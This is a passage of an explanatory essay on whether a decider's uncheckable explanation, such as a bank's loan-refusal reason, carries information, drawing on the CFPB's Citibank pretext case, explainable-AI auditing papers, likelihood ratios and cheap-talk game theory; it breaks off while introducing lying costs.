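# Whether an unverifiable explanation tells us more than a made-up story

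## The question and the argument behind it

Banks, employers, courts and public offices often give a reason when they decide against someone, and in some fields the law requires them to. The recipient can seldom examine the process that produced the decision. People have therefore long complained that such reasons are worthless, because the decider could have made them up without the recipient noticing. Whether this complaint is right depends partly on probability and partly on what people want from a reason.

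Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and writes to her that her income is too low. She knows what she earns, but not whether the bank has a minimum income, what that minimum is, what else was in her file, or whether the person or program that handled the file looked at her income. The bank may well be telling the truth, but she has no way of finding out.

Lenders use this sentence routinely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for consumer lending, publishes sample refusal notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One of them has 23 ready-made reasons for the lender to tick, among them "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a blank line for any other. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can truthfully write only "length of residence" and leave her to guess that the residence was too short.

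### What the bank may be doing when it gives a reason

The decider is whoever makes the decision and gives the reason, whether a loan officer, a bank or a computer program. The recipient is the applicant.

An explanation is a statement of what led the decider to this decision. If the bank means "your income is too low" as an explanation, it is claiming that someone or something compared her income with a standard and that the refusal resulted from that comparison. The explanation is faithful if it matches what happened. American lending rules require an explanation in this sense. According to the CFPB's commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender does not comply if it ticks the closest box on the form but never used the factor named there. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks, and disregards those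 from finance companies, has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

A justification states what supports the decision, whether or not it influenced the person who made it. Suppose the repayments would take half of the applicant's pay. That is a decent ground for refusing her, even if the loan officer never reached the page with her income and turned her down because of her surname. The same five words can serve as a justification or as an explanation. She can dispute them as a justification with a payslip and a calculator, but the payslip only proves what she earns, so it can't settle whether her earnings had anything to do with the refusal.

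A fabrication is an explanation that the decider invents, knowing that it is not the real reason. It is a pretext if it gives a permissible reason to hide an impermissible one. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank describes an unusually explicit example. According to the order, staff who reviewed applications for certain store-branded credit cards between 2015 and 2021 often refused people whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, which they took as a sign of Armenian origin, especially if the address was in or near Glendale, California. In 2016 one employee told a colleague about declining an applicant for "possible credit abuse/YAN" and added, "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague offered several, and within a second the first employee replied with the chosen wording, "declined due to possible credit abuse". This left out the surname but kept the suspicion that staff attached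 to such surnames. Citibank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFPB put the total of fines and redress at $25.9 million.

A confabulation is an explanation that a decider gives sincerely, without having access to the real reason. For example, a loan officer may be certain that he rejected an applicant because of income, although he would have approved the same figures from someone with a different accent. He is not lying, but his rejection letter reads the same as one from a colleague who is. A fine for lying may deter the colleague, but not the officer, who does not know that he has anything to hide.

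### Unverifiable by whom

People who say that an explanation "cannot be verified" may mean only that nobody has checked it yet. The bank's letter arrived this morning, and nobody has compared its explanation with the file in the bank's system, though any employee with a password could. The explanation is unverified, but a check could still show it to be right or wrong.

They may also mean that this particular recipient cannot check the explanation, though somebody else could. The loan applicant is in this position, and so were the people whom Citibank turned down, who had at most a notice with a reason on it. The CFPB could check the same explanation because it had internal messages and regression analyses of the bank's decisions, which found that the bank refused applicants with the suspect surnames more often than others in a similar situation. Supervisors had told staff not to discuss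 the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, but some of them wrote about it anyway. Calling an explanation unverifiable is therefore incomplete without specifying who cannot verify it.

Finally, they may mean that nobody could ever check it. For example, an officer might decide an application alone, write nothing down, handle no similar application, and then die. Such a case is hard to construct, and even here a colleague might remember a remark the officer made. Arguments against unverifiable explanations tend to rely on this extreme case, although the person they are about merely lacks access to a file.

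The bank's statement is meaningful in all of these situations, even by the standard of the logical positivists, a philosophical movement that began in Vienna. They held that a statement of fact has meaning only if some observation could bear on it. Ayer gave this doctrine its best-known English form in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* calls him the movement's leading English representative. He rejected metaphysical claims, such as the claim that "the Absolute" enters into evolution, because he could conceive of no test for them. But he accepted the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon as meaningful, because everybody knew what looking would involve, even though nobody in 1936 could go and look. The applicant likewise knows what would bear on the bank's statement: the officer's notes, the scoring sheet,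 and the bank's decisions on other people with her income. The statement is either true or false, and if there is something wrong with it, the problem is not a lack of meaning.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's complaint is about evidence. It goes as follows.

1. The recipient cannot check the explanation against the process that led to the decision.
2. A decider with a different reason could have given the same explanation.
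3. So the explanation is as likely if it is false as if it is true.
4. What is equally likely either way is no evidence.
5. So the explanation gives the recipient no information about the real reason.
6. So it is worthless.

Computer scientists have helped sharpen the opening premises. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service that explains its decisions to a club bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin. Since that is illegal, he gives each of them another reason that they are likely to accept. Le Merrer and Trédan then ask what a person turned away can check. If the bouncer blames her white shoes, she can check that she is wearing them and that the reason fits the outcome, since she was refused entry. She cannot check whether everyone in white shoes is refused. Similarly, the loan applicant can confirm her income and the refusal,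 but not whether the bank refuses everyone on that income.

Le Merrer and Trédan describe how a dishonest decider can exploit this gap. The decider first uses the forbidden feature to reach its decision. It then looks for a second rule that uses only permissible features and gives the same result for this one person, and it offers that rule as the explanation. If the bank refuses the applicant for her surname and she earns 30,000 a year, it can tell her that it requires a minimum income of 35,000. Everything she can check will be consistent with that explanation. Such a rule always exists, because in the worst case the bank could adopt one that refuses anyone who matches her in every permissible detail and accepts everybody else. Few people would find that rule convincing, so Le Merrer and Trédan also construct more natural-looking rules that give the same result.

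That is strong support for the premise that a decider with a different reason could have given the same explanation, at least where one person receives one explanation. The principle that what is equally likely either way is no evidence hardly needs support. A smoke alarm that goes off as often without a fire as with one is no sign of fire. (In the language of probability its likelihood ratio is one: the ringing is exactly as probable given a fire as given none.)

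Nobody seems to have published the argument in these six steps, but its conclusion is in print. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, write that where explanations matter or the law requires them, it must be possible to verify or audit them, since otherwise they "would be completely useless". Their concern is fabrication by, for example, a company that screens job applications with a machine-learning model. The company controls both the model and the software that explains it, and has a strong motive to appear fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations may need an impossibly large number of them, which leaves users unable to rule out that the explanations are "completely made-up". Kayser-Bril (2019), in *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, had already drawn a similar conclusion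 from the bouncer paper for a general audience, writing that the explanations companies such as Facebook and Google offer their users "cannot be trusted".

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call explanations "completely useless" only when they cannot be audited, and they recommend an auditor with access to the model. On their view, the bank's letter might be perfectly useful even if the applicant cannot check it, as long as someone else can. The six-step argument makes a broader claim, because it starts from the recipient's own inability to check the explanation.

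They also put the verdict in a parenthesis and do not argue for it there. The closest they come to an argument elsewhere in the paper is the remark that a tool whose explanations do not match the model could be made to support any explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan similarly say that an explanation with no connection to the decision brings no information about it. Both remarks are surely right, but they concern explanations that are in fact unfaithful. An honest bank's letter is connected with its decision whether or not the applicant can see the connection. To get from "she cannot check it" to "it tells her nothing", the sceptic needs the claim in step 3 that the letter is equally likely whether what it says is true or false.

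### Where the argument can be disputed

That claim does not follow from step 2 as it stands, because step 2 is about what a decider could say and step 3 is about how likely it is to say it. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a false explanation is always available, but not that a bank with something to hide would write "your income is too low" just as often as a bank for which income was the reason. The second bank has one accurate box to tick on the sample form, while the first can choose any box that fits the applicant, such as her short employment or thin credit history. But a careful liar picks the most believable reason, and for somebody on a modest salary that could be income nearly every time. Knowing that a bank could lie is therefore not enough to tell whether the two probabilities are far apart or close together, which depends on the liar's options and the consequences of lying.

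Calling the letter worthless because it gives no information about the real reason assumes that the applicant has no other use for it. But she might learn from it that the bank misread her payslip, and tell the bank. She might also judge the reason as a justification, by asking whether an income like hers is a fair ground for refusing a loan of this size. Other uses depend more on whether the stated reason is true. Le Merrer and Trédan mention that a person whom the bouncer turns away can correct whatever he objected to and come back, but new shoes will help her only if the shoes were the problem. An applicant who spends a year raising her income in response to a fabricated reason may be worse off than one who got no reason.

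The argument also depends heavily on what counts as a check in step 1. If a check has to be conclusive proof, the premise is true of practically every statement about why somebody did something, and the argument would rule out many explanations that people sensibly rely on. In *The Elimination Of Metaphysics*, the opening chapter of his book, Ayer likewise gave up conclusive verification as a test of meaning because it would have ruled out scientific laws and history along with metaphysics. He asked only whether any observation would be relevant. By that standard, the applicant has more to go on than the sceptic allows.

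Suppose the bank had written that she would have got the loan on an income of 35,000. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditing with explanations, separates two claims in this statement. The first is that the altered application would succeed, which an auditor can test by submitting it to the computer system with invented figures. The second is that no smaller change would have been enough, which takes far more work to establish. A real applicant who submitted invented figures would be lying about her income, so she couldn't honestly test even the first claim until she earned that much.

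She could also compare her explanation with other people's. If the bouncer blames white shoes and then lets in somebody wearing them, Kayser-Bril writes, "we know the bouncer lied". That holds if the bouncer claimed to be stating a complete rule, but lenders don't claim this when they tick a box. A bank might refuse one applicant because of her income and lend to her neighbour on the same income because the neighbour has no debts, and both letters could be truthful. A mismatch like this doesn't prove that the bank lied, but it gives the applicant a reason to ask questions, which is more than step 1 seems to allow.

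In their interview with Kayser-Bril, Le Merrer and Trédan point to a different kind of check. Food inspectors go into a restaurant's kitchen, measure the temperature of the fridge and look for rodents, rather than judging the restaurant by looking at its dishes. The diner does none of this and may never learn that an inspector came. The sceptic's first premise covers only what the recipient of a letter can check herself. It does not address whether a check that somebody else could make, out of her sight, should change what she believes about the letter.

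## When an explanation carries information

An inspection can matter to a loan applicant even if she never hears about it, because it may change how often banks write false explanations. To judge her letter, she needs to estimate how often a bank with a different reason would have written the same explanation.

### How often a fabricator would say it

Suppose a woman who has been refused a loan thinks, before she opens the bank's letter, that there is a 60 per cent chance her income was the reason. Suppose also that loan officers who refuse someone because of her income say so 95 times out of 100, and otherwise tick another box that also applies. The letter gives her income as the reason. How much this should change her estimate depends on how often officers who are hiding their real reason also give income.

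An applicant learns nothing about the real reason for a refusal from a letter that blames income if officers with a hidden reason write "income" as often as officers whose reason is income. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, 60 for their income and 40 for a hidden reason, and 95 per cent of each group get a letter that blames income. That is 57 people in the first group and 38 in the second, so the letter is true for 57 of the 95 people who get it. This is 60 per cent, the same as the share of all 100 applicants who were refused for their income. If officers with a hidden reason write "income" only half the time, 20 people in the second group get the letter instead of 38, and it is true for 57 people out of 77, or 74 per cent.

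The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9. The applicant's odds before the letter were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 1.9 gives odds of 2.85, which is a probability of 74 per cent. A statement is evidence for a claim if the ratio is above one and against it if below one.

Mutual information measures how much applicants learn from such letters, as the average drop in their uncertainty about the real reason. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. An applicant who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that income was the real reason starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A letter that gives income as the reason lowers this to 0.83 bits. A letter that gives any other reason lowers it to 0.56 bits, because the chance that income was the real reason falls to 13 per cent. Since 77 applicants in 100 get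 the letter about income and 23 get a different one, the average drop is about 0.21 bits.

| How often officers with a hidden reason write "income" | Likelihood ratio | Chance that income was the reason, given the letter | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 59% | 0.02 bits |
| 95% | 1 | 60% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 1.9 | 74% | 0.21 bits |
| 20% | 4.75 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 5% | 19 | 97% | 0.69 bits |

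In every row, an officer with a hidden reason could have written the letter. The sceptic's claim that the letter is equally likely whether it is true or false holds only in the 95 per cent row. If officers with a hidden reason always write "income", the letter counts slightly against income, because honest officers occasionally write something else.

The applicant won't know which row describes her bank, but the letter can still raise her estimate above 60 per cent. If she thinks 95 per cent and 50 per cent are equally likely, she should expect officers with a hidden reason to write "income" 72.5 per cent of the time, which makes the chance that the letter is true 66 per cent. The letter gives her no support for its claim only if she expects liars to name income at least as often as honest officers do. Liars may name it less often, for instance because they fear discovery.

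### Information about what

The 0.21 bits are information about the real reason. The same letter can carry more or less information about other things.

A bank's explanation for refusing an applicant can carry information about how it decides about other people. If the bank writes that it requires an income of 35,000, the applicant may predict that it will also refuse her brother, who earns 32,000. This prediction could come true even if the officer invented the minimum. For example, the bank might look at what applicants have left after paying rent, and most people on that income might have too little. Conversely, if the bank truthfully says it refused her because of her references, she learns the reason but hardly anything about her brother's chances.

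A stated reason can also show what the decision-maker thinks he is allowed to say. The Citibank employee who asked a colleague for reasons he could use settled on "possible credit abuse". Even if that reason was a lie, an applicant new to the country could learn from it that American lenders consider suspected abuse an acceptable reason to refuse credit. Someone who already knew this would learn nothing.

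A faithful explanation, one that matches the program behind a decision, may still reveal little about the world outside the program. If a bank's program counts a short residence against applicants, a faithful explanation will reveal that, but not whether people who have recently moved are worse at repaying loans, or why. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) makes this point about models in science. A model that predicts well, together with a faithful explanation of it, can suggest hypotheses about how a phenomenon works, but scientists need other evidence to support them.

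### What a merely plausible story conveys

People who ask for an explanation sometimes want to know how such a thing could have happened at all. The philosopher William Dray drew attention to these "how-possibly" explanations in 1957, in response to Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. Dray thought it could be enough to name one or a few conditions the event required, even if nobody knew what had made it certain.

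Suppose the applicant has never missed a payment and cannot see how an honest bank could refuse her. The remark about her income may clear this up, because it had not occurred to her that banks compare repayments with pay. *How to Explain How-Possibly* describes this as the relief of an "imaginative frustration". She already knew that a refusal was possible, since she got one, but now she can picture how it might have happened. The remark would help her just as much in this way if the officer had invented it without looking at her income.

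The story does have to be possible, and a credible-sounding story may not be. If the bank's software never reads the income field, her refusal can't have happened the way she now pictures it. Scientists face a similar problem with highly simplified models. The economist Robert Sugden suggested that such a model shows what is possible if its imaginary world is credible in the way a realistic novel is. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* calls this idea suggestive but asks for a more precise account of credibility.

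Dray thought how-possibly explanations were complete, while the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon helped make prominent the view that they are incomplete. Each view seems right about a different question. The explanation is complete if the applicant only wants to know how an honest bank could refuse her, but incomplete if she wants to know why this bank did.

Biologists have had trouble with unfinished explanations of this kind. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked colleagues who divided an organism into traits and proposed a separate story about how natural selection had favoured each one. Critics call these "just-so stories", after Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got his spots. Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists accepted such stories for their plausibility alone and tended to replace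 a failed story with another of the same kind. They also said that biologists confused a trait's use with its origin. For example, male tyrannosaurs may have used their tiny front legs to arouse females, but that would not explain why the legs became so small.

Plausibility alone is a poor reason to accept a story. An inventive biologist can find a plausible story for almost any trait, whatever its origin, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that someone is almost as likely to find such a story if it is false as if it is true. The story does add a candidate explanation, which is useful if someone goes on to test it.

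### Which rules an explanation leaves open

Automated decisions often come with more elaborate explanations, which software computes from the decision rule itself. One might expect them to carry information as long as they are true. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show that many of them carry none. (The paper also circulates as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are among its authors.)

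Günther and colleagues' definition starts with the rules that the bank might be using, given what the applicant already knows. For example, she may know that the bank adds up points for income, savings and so on, but not how many points. Her result eliminates every rule that would have given her a different result, and the remaining rules form the "predict" set. The explanation may eliminate more rules, leaving the "explain" set, which contains those that would have given her both the same result and the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial if it eliminates even one rule from the predict set. They call it informative only if the explain set is also less complex than the predict set.

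They measure the complexity of a set of rules by how well its rules can fit pure chance, a standard quantity in machine learning theory called Rademacher complexity. Suppose we pick some applicants at random and toss a coin for each, with heads for "accept" and tails for "refuse". We then find the rule in the set that agrees best with the coins. Its score is the share of applicants on whom it agrees with the coins minus the share on whom it disagrees. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best score over all possible samples and tosses.

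A set with only one rule scores zero on average, because the coins agree with that rule half the time. A set that always contains a rule that matches the coins scores one. With two applicants, a set that contains only "accept everybody" and "refuse everybody" scores one half on average, because one rule matches both coins when they land the same way, and both rules score zero when the coins differ. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) compares a highly flexible set of rules to the minds of children who imagine dragons in clouds.

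Günther and colleagues first apply the definition to an invented explanation. If the bank makes up a plausible explanation without looking at its rule, it would have given the same explanation under any rule. The explain set is then identical to the predict set, so the explanation is uninformative. This resembles the 95 per cent row of the table, where the letter was equally likely whatever the real reason was.

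An explanation can also be true but uninformative. Suppose the bank explains the refusal by repeating that it refused her. This is accurate, specific to her, and dependent on the rule the bank used, but she already knew it. Other uninformative explanations are harder to spot. Some methods pick out a few facts from an application that are enough for the program to reach the same decision when the rest are deleted. According to *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), one can always find an explanation that passes this test, but for some tasks such explanations provide no information about the program.

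Suppose the bank gives the applicant the gradient, a list of how fast her score would change with a small change in each of her figures. Suppose also that the bank's rule is linear, so that every extra 1,000 of income adds the same number of points. She has 60 points, needs 70, and learns from the gradient that another 1,000 would add two, so she can work out that she needs to earn 5,000 more. She could even reconstruct the entire rule from her score and the full gradient, and predict the bank's decision about anybody. The explain set contains a single rule, so the set's complexity is zero.

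Now suppose the rule is only roughly linear, and the score can depart from the straight line in tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient is still correct, but it depends on where in a wiggle her income lies. Her score might fall with the next small rise in income and recover with the one after that. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is now uninformative. They take the rule that best fits the coin tosses and bend it in a tiny region around the applicant until it has the stated gradient there. This doesn't change its results for the randomly chosen applicants, so the remaining rules fit the tosses as well as before.

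### Where common methods fail

The same problem affects widely used explanation methods. Several of the results concern decision trees, which are rules made up of a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than 35,000. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions that can apply to one applicant.

| Method | What the applicant gets | Uninformative if the rule could be | Informative if |
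|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast her score changes with each figure | Any differentiable function (one without jumps or corners) | The slopes have a known limit and change only gradually |
| SHAP | How far each figure moved her score from the average | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A range of applications, most of which get the same decision as hers | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or all applications in the range get the same decision |
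| Counterfactual | One altered application that would get a different decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or no smaller change would have altered the decision |

The result for SHAP is perhaps the most surprising, because SHAP takes into account how the rule treats many other applications. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) discusses an earlier result showing that methods of this family can recover additive rules, in which each figure contributes separately to the score. Günther and colleagues find that SHAP is uninformative even for an additive rule if each contribution can vary arbitrarily with its figure. The applicant may learn that an income of 30,000 lowered her score by eight points, but for all she knows an income of 31,000 would have lowered it by twenty.

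*XAudit* separated two claims that a counterfactual explanation can make. The first, that the altered application would succeed, is uninformative by itself if the rule can be arbitrarily complex. The second, that no smaller change would have been enough, is informative even then, because it covers a whole range of applications around the real one. Günther and colleagues add that the software used in practice never guarantees the second claim.

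Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe what this could mean for a borrower. A bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years and apply again at 34. But by then she will no longer match the applicant described in the explanation, and she might be refused under a complex rule because she is older or has saved slightly more than $14,000. Günther and colleagues want the bank to add a card that states how far she can depart from the suggested figures before the advice fails. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it holds throughout some region, however small, but admit that most people would probably find a tiny region useless.

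These remedies all require the applicant to know more about either the rule or how widely the explanation holds. She would normally have to get that information from the bank, and she could not check it either. The definition assumes that the provider either computed the explanation from the rule or ignored the rule altogether. It does not cover a bank that is honest with some applicants and lies to others. In that case she still needs the likelihood ratio to judge how far to believe the explanation, because the definition only measures what she would learn by believing it.

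### Possible rules and likely rules

How much an explanation tells someone depends on what they already know. An applicant who knows that every bank adds two points per 1,000 of income learns nothing when her own bank tells her so. If she knows only that the bank uses some computer program, the same fact may be just as useless, because too many programs fit it. It helps her most if she knows that the rule is linear but not how much income counts.

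Such knowledge can also expose a misleading set of explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule under which an income above 50,000 helps applicants of one gender and harms those of the other. No linear rule can do this. If a bank claims to use a linear rule but its explanations to several applicants show this pattern, the applicants can tell that something is wrong.

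The only published objections to the definition seem to come from Günther and colleagues themselves. One is that an explanation of a single decision need not reveal anything about the rule as a whole. They reply that all practical methods also examine how the rule treats other applications, so the explanations these methods produce should restrict what the rule can be. This is a good answer for comparing methods, but some applicants care only about how the rule treats one particular application. Suppose the bank misread the applicant's income as 30,000 when it is 35,000, and writes that 35,000 would have been enough. She can send in her payslip, and her corrected application will exactly match the one the bank says it would have approved. If the bank's statement is true, it tells her what she needs to know, although the definition counts it as uninformative if the rule could be any continuous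 function.

Günther and colleagues also concede that their definition establishes only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) counts bits, but at an earlier stage, when the software that produces the explanation tries out altered inputs on the model. Suppose the software has to find which three of 20 features matter. There are 1,140 possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes about ten bits. If each of the model's answers supplies at most half a bit, the software needs at least 20 or so queries to do this reliably. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if a task requires more bits per query than the model's answers can supply, the probability of a mistake approaches 1 as the task and the number of queries grow together. An honest provider may therefore give a wrong explanation because its software made too few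 queries.

A more basic problem is that the definition depends on which rules are possible, not on how likely they are. A set's complexity depends on whichever rule fits the coins best, so some very strange rules can make an explanation count as uninformative even if hardly any bank would use them. The sceptic similarly moves from what a liar could write to what he is likely to write. But an applicant who is fairly confident that her bank uses a simple points system can learn a lot from being told that $14,000 would have been enough.

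In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may seem unlikely to use a strange rule, but they answer that the applicant cannot take this for granted. She doesn't need certainty, because the advice would already be somewhat useful if the bank very probably used an ordinary rule. Their worry is still realistic, since their example of a strange rule comes from a random forest, a popular type of program that combines many decision trees. How much the applicant can learn from her counterfactual therefore depends partly on how common such programs are among lenders like hers.

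## What an interested party's uncheckable word can tell

A bank that wants to mislead a refused applicant has to consider what she will do after reading its letter. Some lies would lead her to do something the bank doesn't want, so it has a reason to avoid them even if nobody could catch it. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s as "cheap talk", meaning statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and can't be checked. Their models show when a liar is as likely as an honest speaker to make a given statement, as the sceptic assumes, and when he is less likely.

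### When exaggeration would overshoot

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something a receiver does not and sends her a message, and she then does something that affects them both. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant how far her application fell short, on a scale from 0 (almost approved) to 1 (nowhere near). Before she reads the letter, every shortfall seems equally likely to her. She wants to improve her finances by exactly the shortfall and then reapply. The bank would like her to improve them by slightly more, because that would make her a safer borrower.

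In the most common version of the model, the applicant's payoff is −(θ − a)², where θ is her shortfall and a is her improvement. The bank's payoff is −(θ + b − a)², where b is its bias. If b is 0.1, the bank would like an applicant with a shortfall of 0.5 to improve by 0.6. Both sides know the bias.

The bank can credibly tell her whether the shortfall is small, meaning below 0.3, or large, but not its exact size. If she believed its exact figures, it would write 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would write 0.7. The average small shortfall is 0.15 and the average large one is 0.65, so she will improve by 0.15 if the bank writes "small" and by 0.65 if it writes "large". Suppose her real shortfall is 0.2 and the bank therefore wants her to improve by 0.3. Improving by 0.15 is less than it wants, but 0.65 is much further off, so it truthfully writes "small".

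The dividing line has to be at 0.3. A bank whose applicant fell short by 0.3 wants her to improve by 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the line were at 0.5, she would improve by 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the message. A bank whose applicant fell short by 0.45 would then want her to improve by 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely write "large".

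Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) use the same numbers as an example in *Noisy talk*. Without any message, the applicant would improve by 0.5, and her expected loss (the average squared error) would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce it to about 0.031. She therefore gains considerably from a statement she cannot check, even though the bank making it would like to mislead her.

A smaller bias allows more messages. The bank must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages at each dividing line, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length L, N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. Dean (2017) derives the same limit in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

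| Bias b | Most messages possible | Applicant's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the bank would write "large" whatever the truth, so its letter tells her nothing. (Sobel and Crawford's general proof that such partitions exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

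Even with a small bias, the bank and the applicant may fail to communicate. If she ignores its letters, the bank has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. This outcome, which economists call babbling, is possible in every cheap-talk model. In *Lecture 4*, for economics students at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that favours the more informative outcome. They suppose a small chance that the bank simply tells the truth and a small chance that the applicant simply believes it. They also assume that a larger shortfall never leads to a smaller claim. In this example, only the outcome with the most messages survives as the two chances shrink to zero.

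Communication can improve when messages are sometimes lost or replaced at random. Blume and colleagues retell an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which one player has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. He sends it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the other player knows which situation they are in. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether he sent it. Both players do better than they would with a reliable pigeon, which would make communication impossible. In the example with a bias of 0.1, replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes it possible to use three different messages and lowers the loss slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

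### A decider who always wants the same reaction

The bank in this model cares somewhat about the truth because it wants an applicant with a small shortfall to do less than one with a large shortfall. Many deciders may only want every refused applicant to accept the refusal. Suppose nine in ten applicants accept a refusal that blames their income, but only seven in ten accept one that blames a short employment history. If both reasons fit an applicant's file, a bank that cares only about acceptance will write "income" whatever its real reason was. The sceptic's third step is then correct, because the bank is equally likely to send that letter whether it is true or false.

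The same reasoning applies to any speaker who always wants to move the listener's opinion in one direction. If two messages led to different opinions, he would always send the one that led to the opinion he preferred. But *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) argues that a speaker with known, fixed motives can sometimes inform a listener.

An example in Wolitzky's lecture, retold here as a story, shows why. A salesman earns a commission of 1 on a cheap product and 2 on an expensive one. Each is equally likely to suit the customer, and she buys a product only if she is at least 75 per cent sure it suits her. The salesman recommends the expensive product to everyone it suits and to a third of those the cheap one suits. When he recommends the cheap product, she knows it suits her and buys it. When he recommends the expensive one, there is a 75 per cent chance that it suits her, which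 leaves her undecided, and she buys it half the time. Either recommendation earns him 1 on average, so he has no reason to change his behaviour. She can learn something from him because she is more suspicious of the recommendation that would pay him more.

Speakers can also inform by making comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), consider a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, and the buyer is just as likely to buy either product on his recommendation, so he gains nothing by lying about which is better. In Wolitzky's version, the two products and buying nothing are each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her. Without advice, she buys half the time. If the seller tells her which product is better, she expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys it two-thirds of the time.

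A refused applicant might likewise believe a bank that says her income was a bigger problem than her credit history, if the reverse would have satisfied her equally well. But banks may prefer to give one reason over the other, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh show how a comparison can still be informative when they do. Their example is a news network that wants its audience to think two scandals are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If it just reported which was worse, it would always name the first. The audience can correct for this by responding less when the network emphasises the first scandal.

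Suppose each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the audience initially rates both at 0.5. When the network plays up the first scandal, the audience should rate the first at 0.56 and the second at 0.26. When it plays up the second, the ratings should be 0.44 and 0.74. Four times the first rating plus the second is 2.5 in both cases, so the network gains nothing by lying. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some comparison of this kind always exists if there are at least two issues, the listener acts on her average estimates, and she knows exactly what the speaker wants.

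The network would have got the same total, 2.5, by staying silent. So its audience learns something about how the two scandals compare, but nothing about the weighted total that the network wants to raise. Similarly, an applicant could learn from a comparison which of her weaknesses counted for more, but not whether the bank had good grounds overall for refusing her.

Assuming that the audience knows exactly what the speaker wants is demanding. Suppose some networks care 4.1 times as much about the first scandal and others 3.9 times, and the audience cannot tell which is which. Each network will then slightly prefer one of the two messages and send it whatever the facts are, so the audience learns about the network's taste but nothing about the scandals. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, credit this objection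 to Diehl and Kuzmics, who showed in 2021 that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative outcomes survives such uncertainty.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh partly anticipated the problem. They show that communication can survive if there are only a few possible kinds of speaker and more issues than kinds, or if unusual speakers are rare enough. Either condition seems possible for banks, but an applicant would have trouble establishing it. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that some of the informative outcomes are restored if the speaker cares even slightly about the truth and this concern outweighs his private quirks. With two possible truths, either a slight dislike of lying or slight sympathy for the listener is enough. With more than two, neither always works, and sympathy can even do harm. For example, a salesman may be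 able to persuade only by leading some customers into a costly mistake, and if he is too kind to do this, customers learn nothing from him.

### Lies that cost something

How much people's uncheckable statements can tell us therefore depends greatly on whether they dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost of lying that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. The cost may come from a bad conscience, the work of falsifying records, or a penalty after a random audit, such as one by a tax authority.

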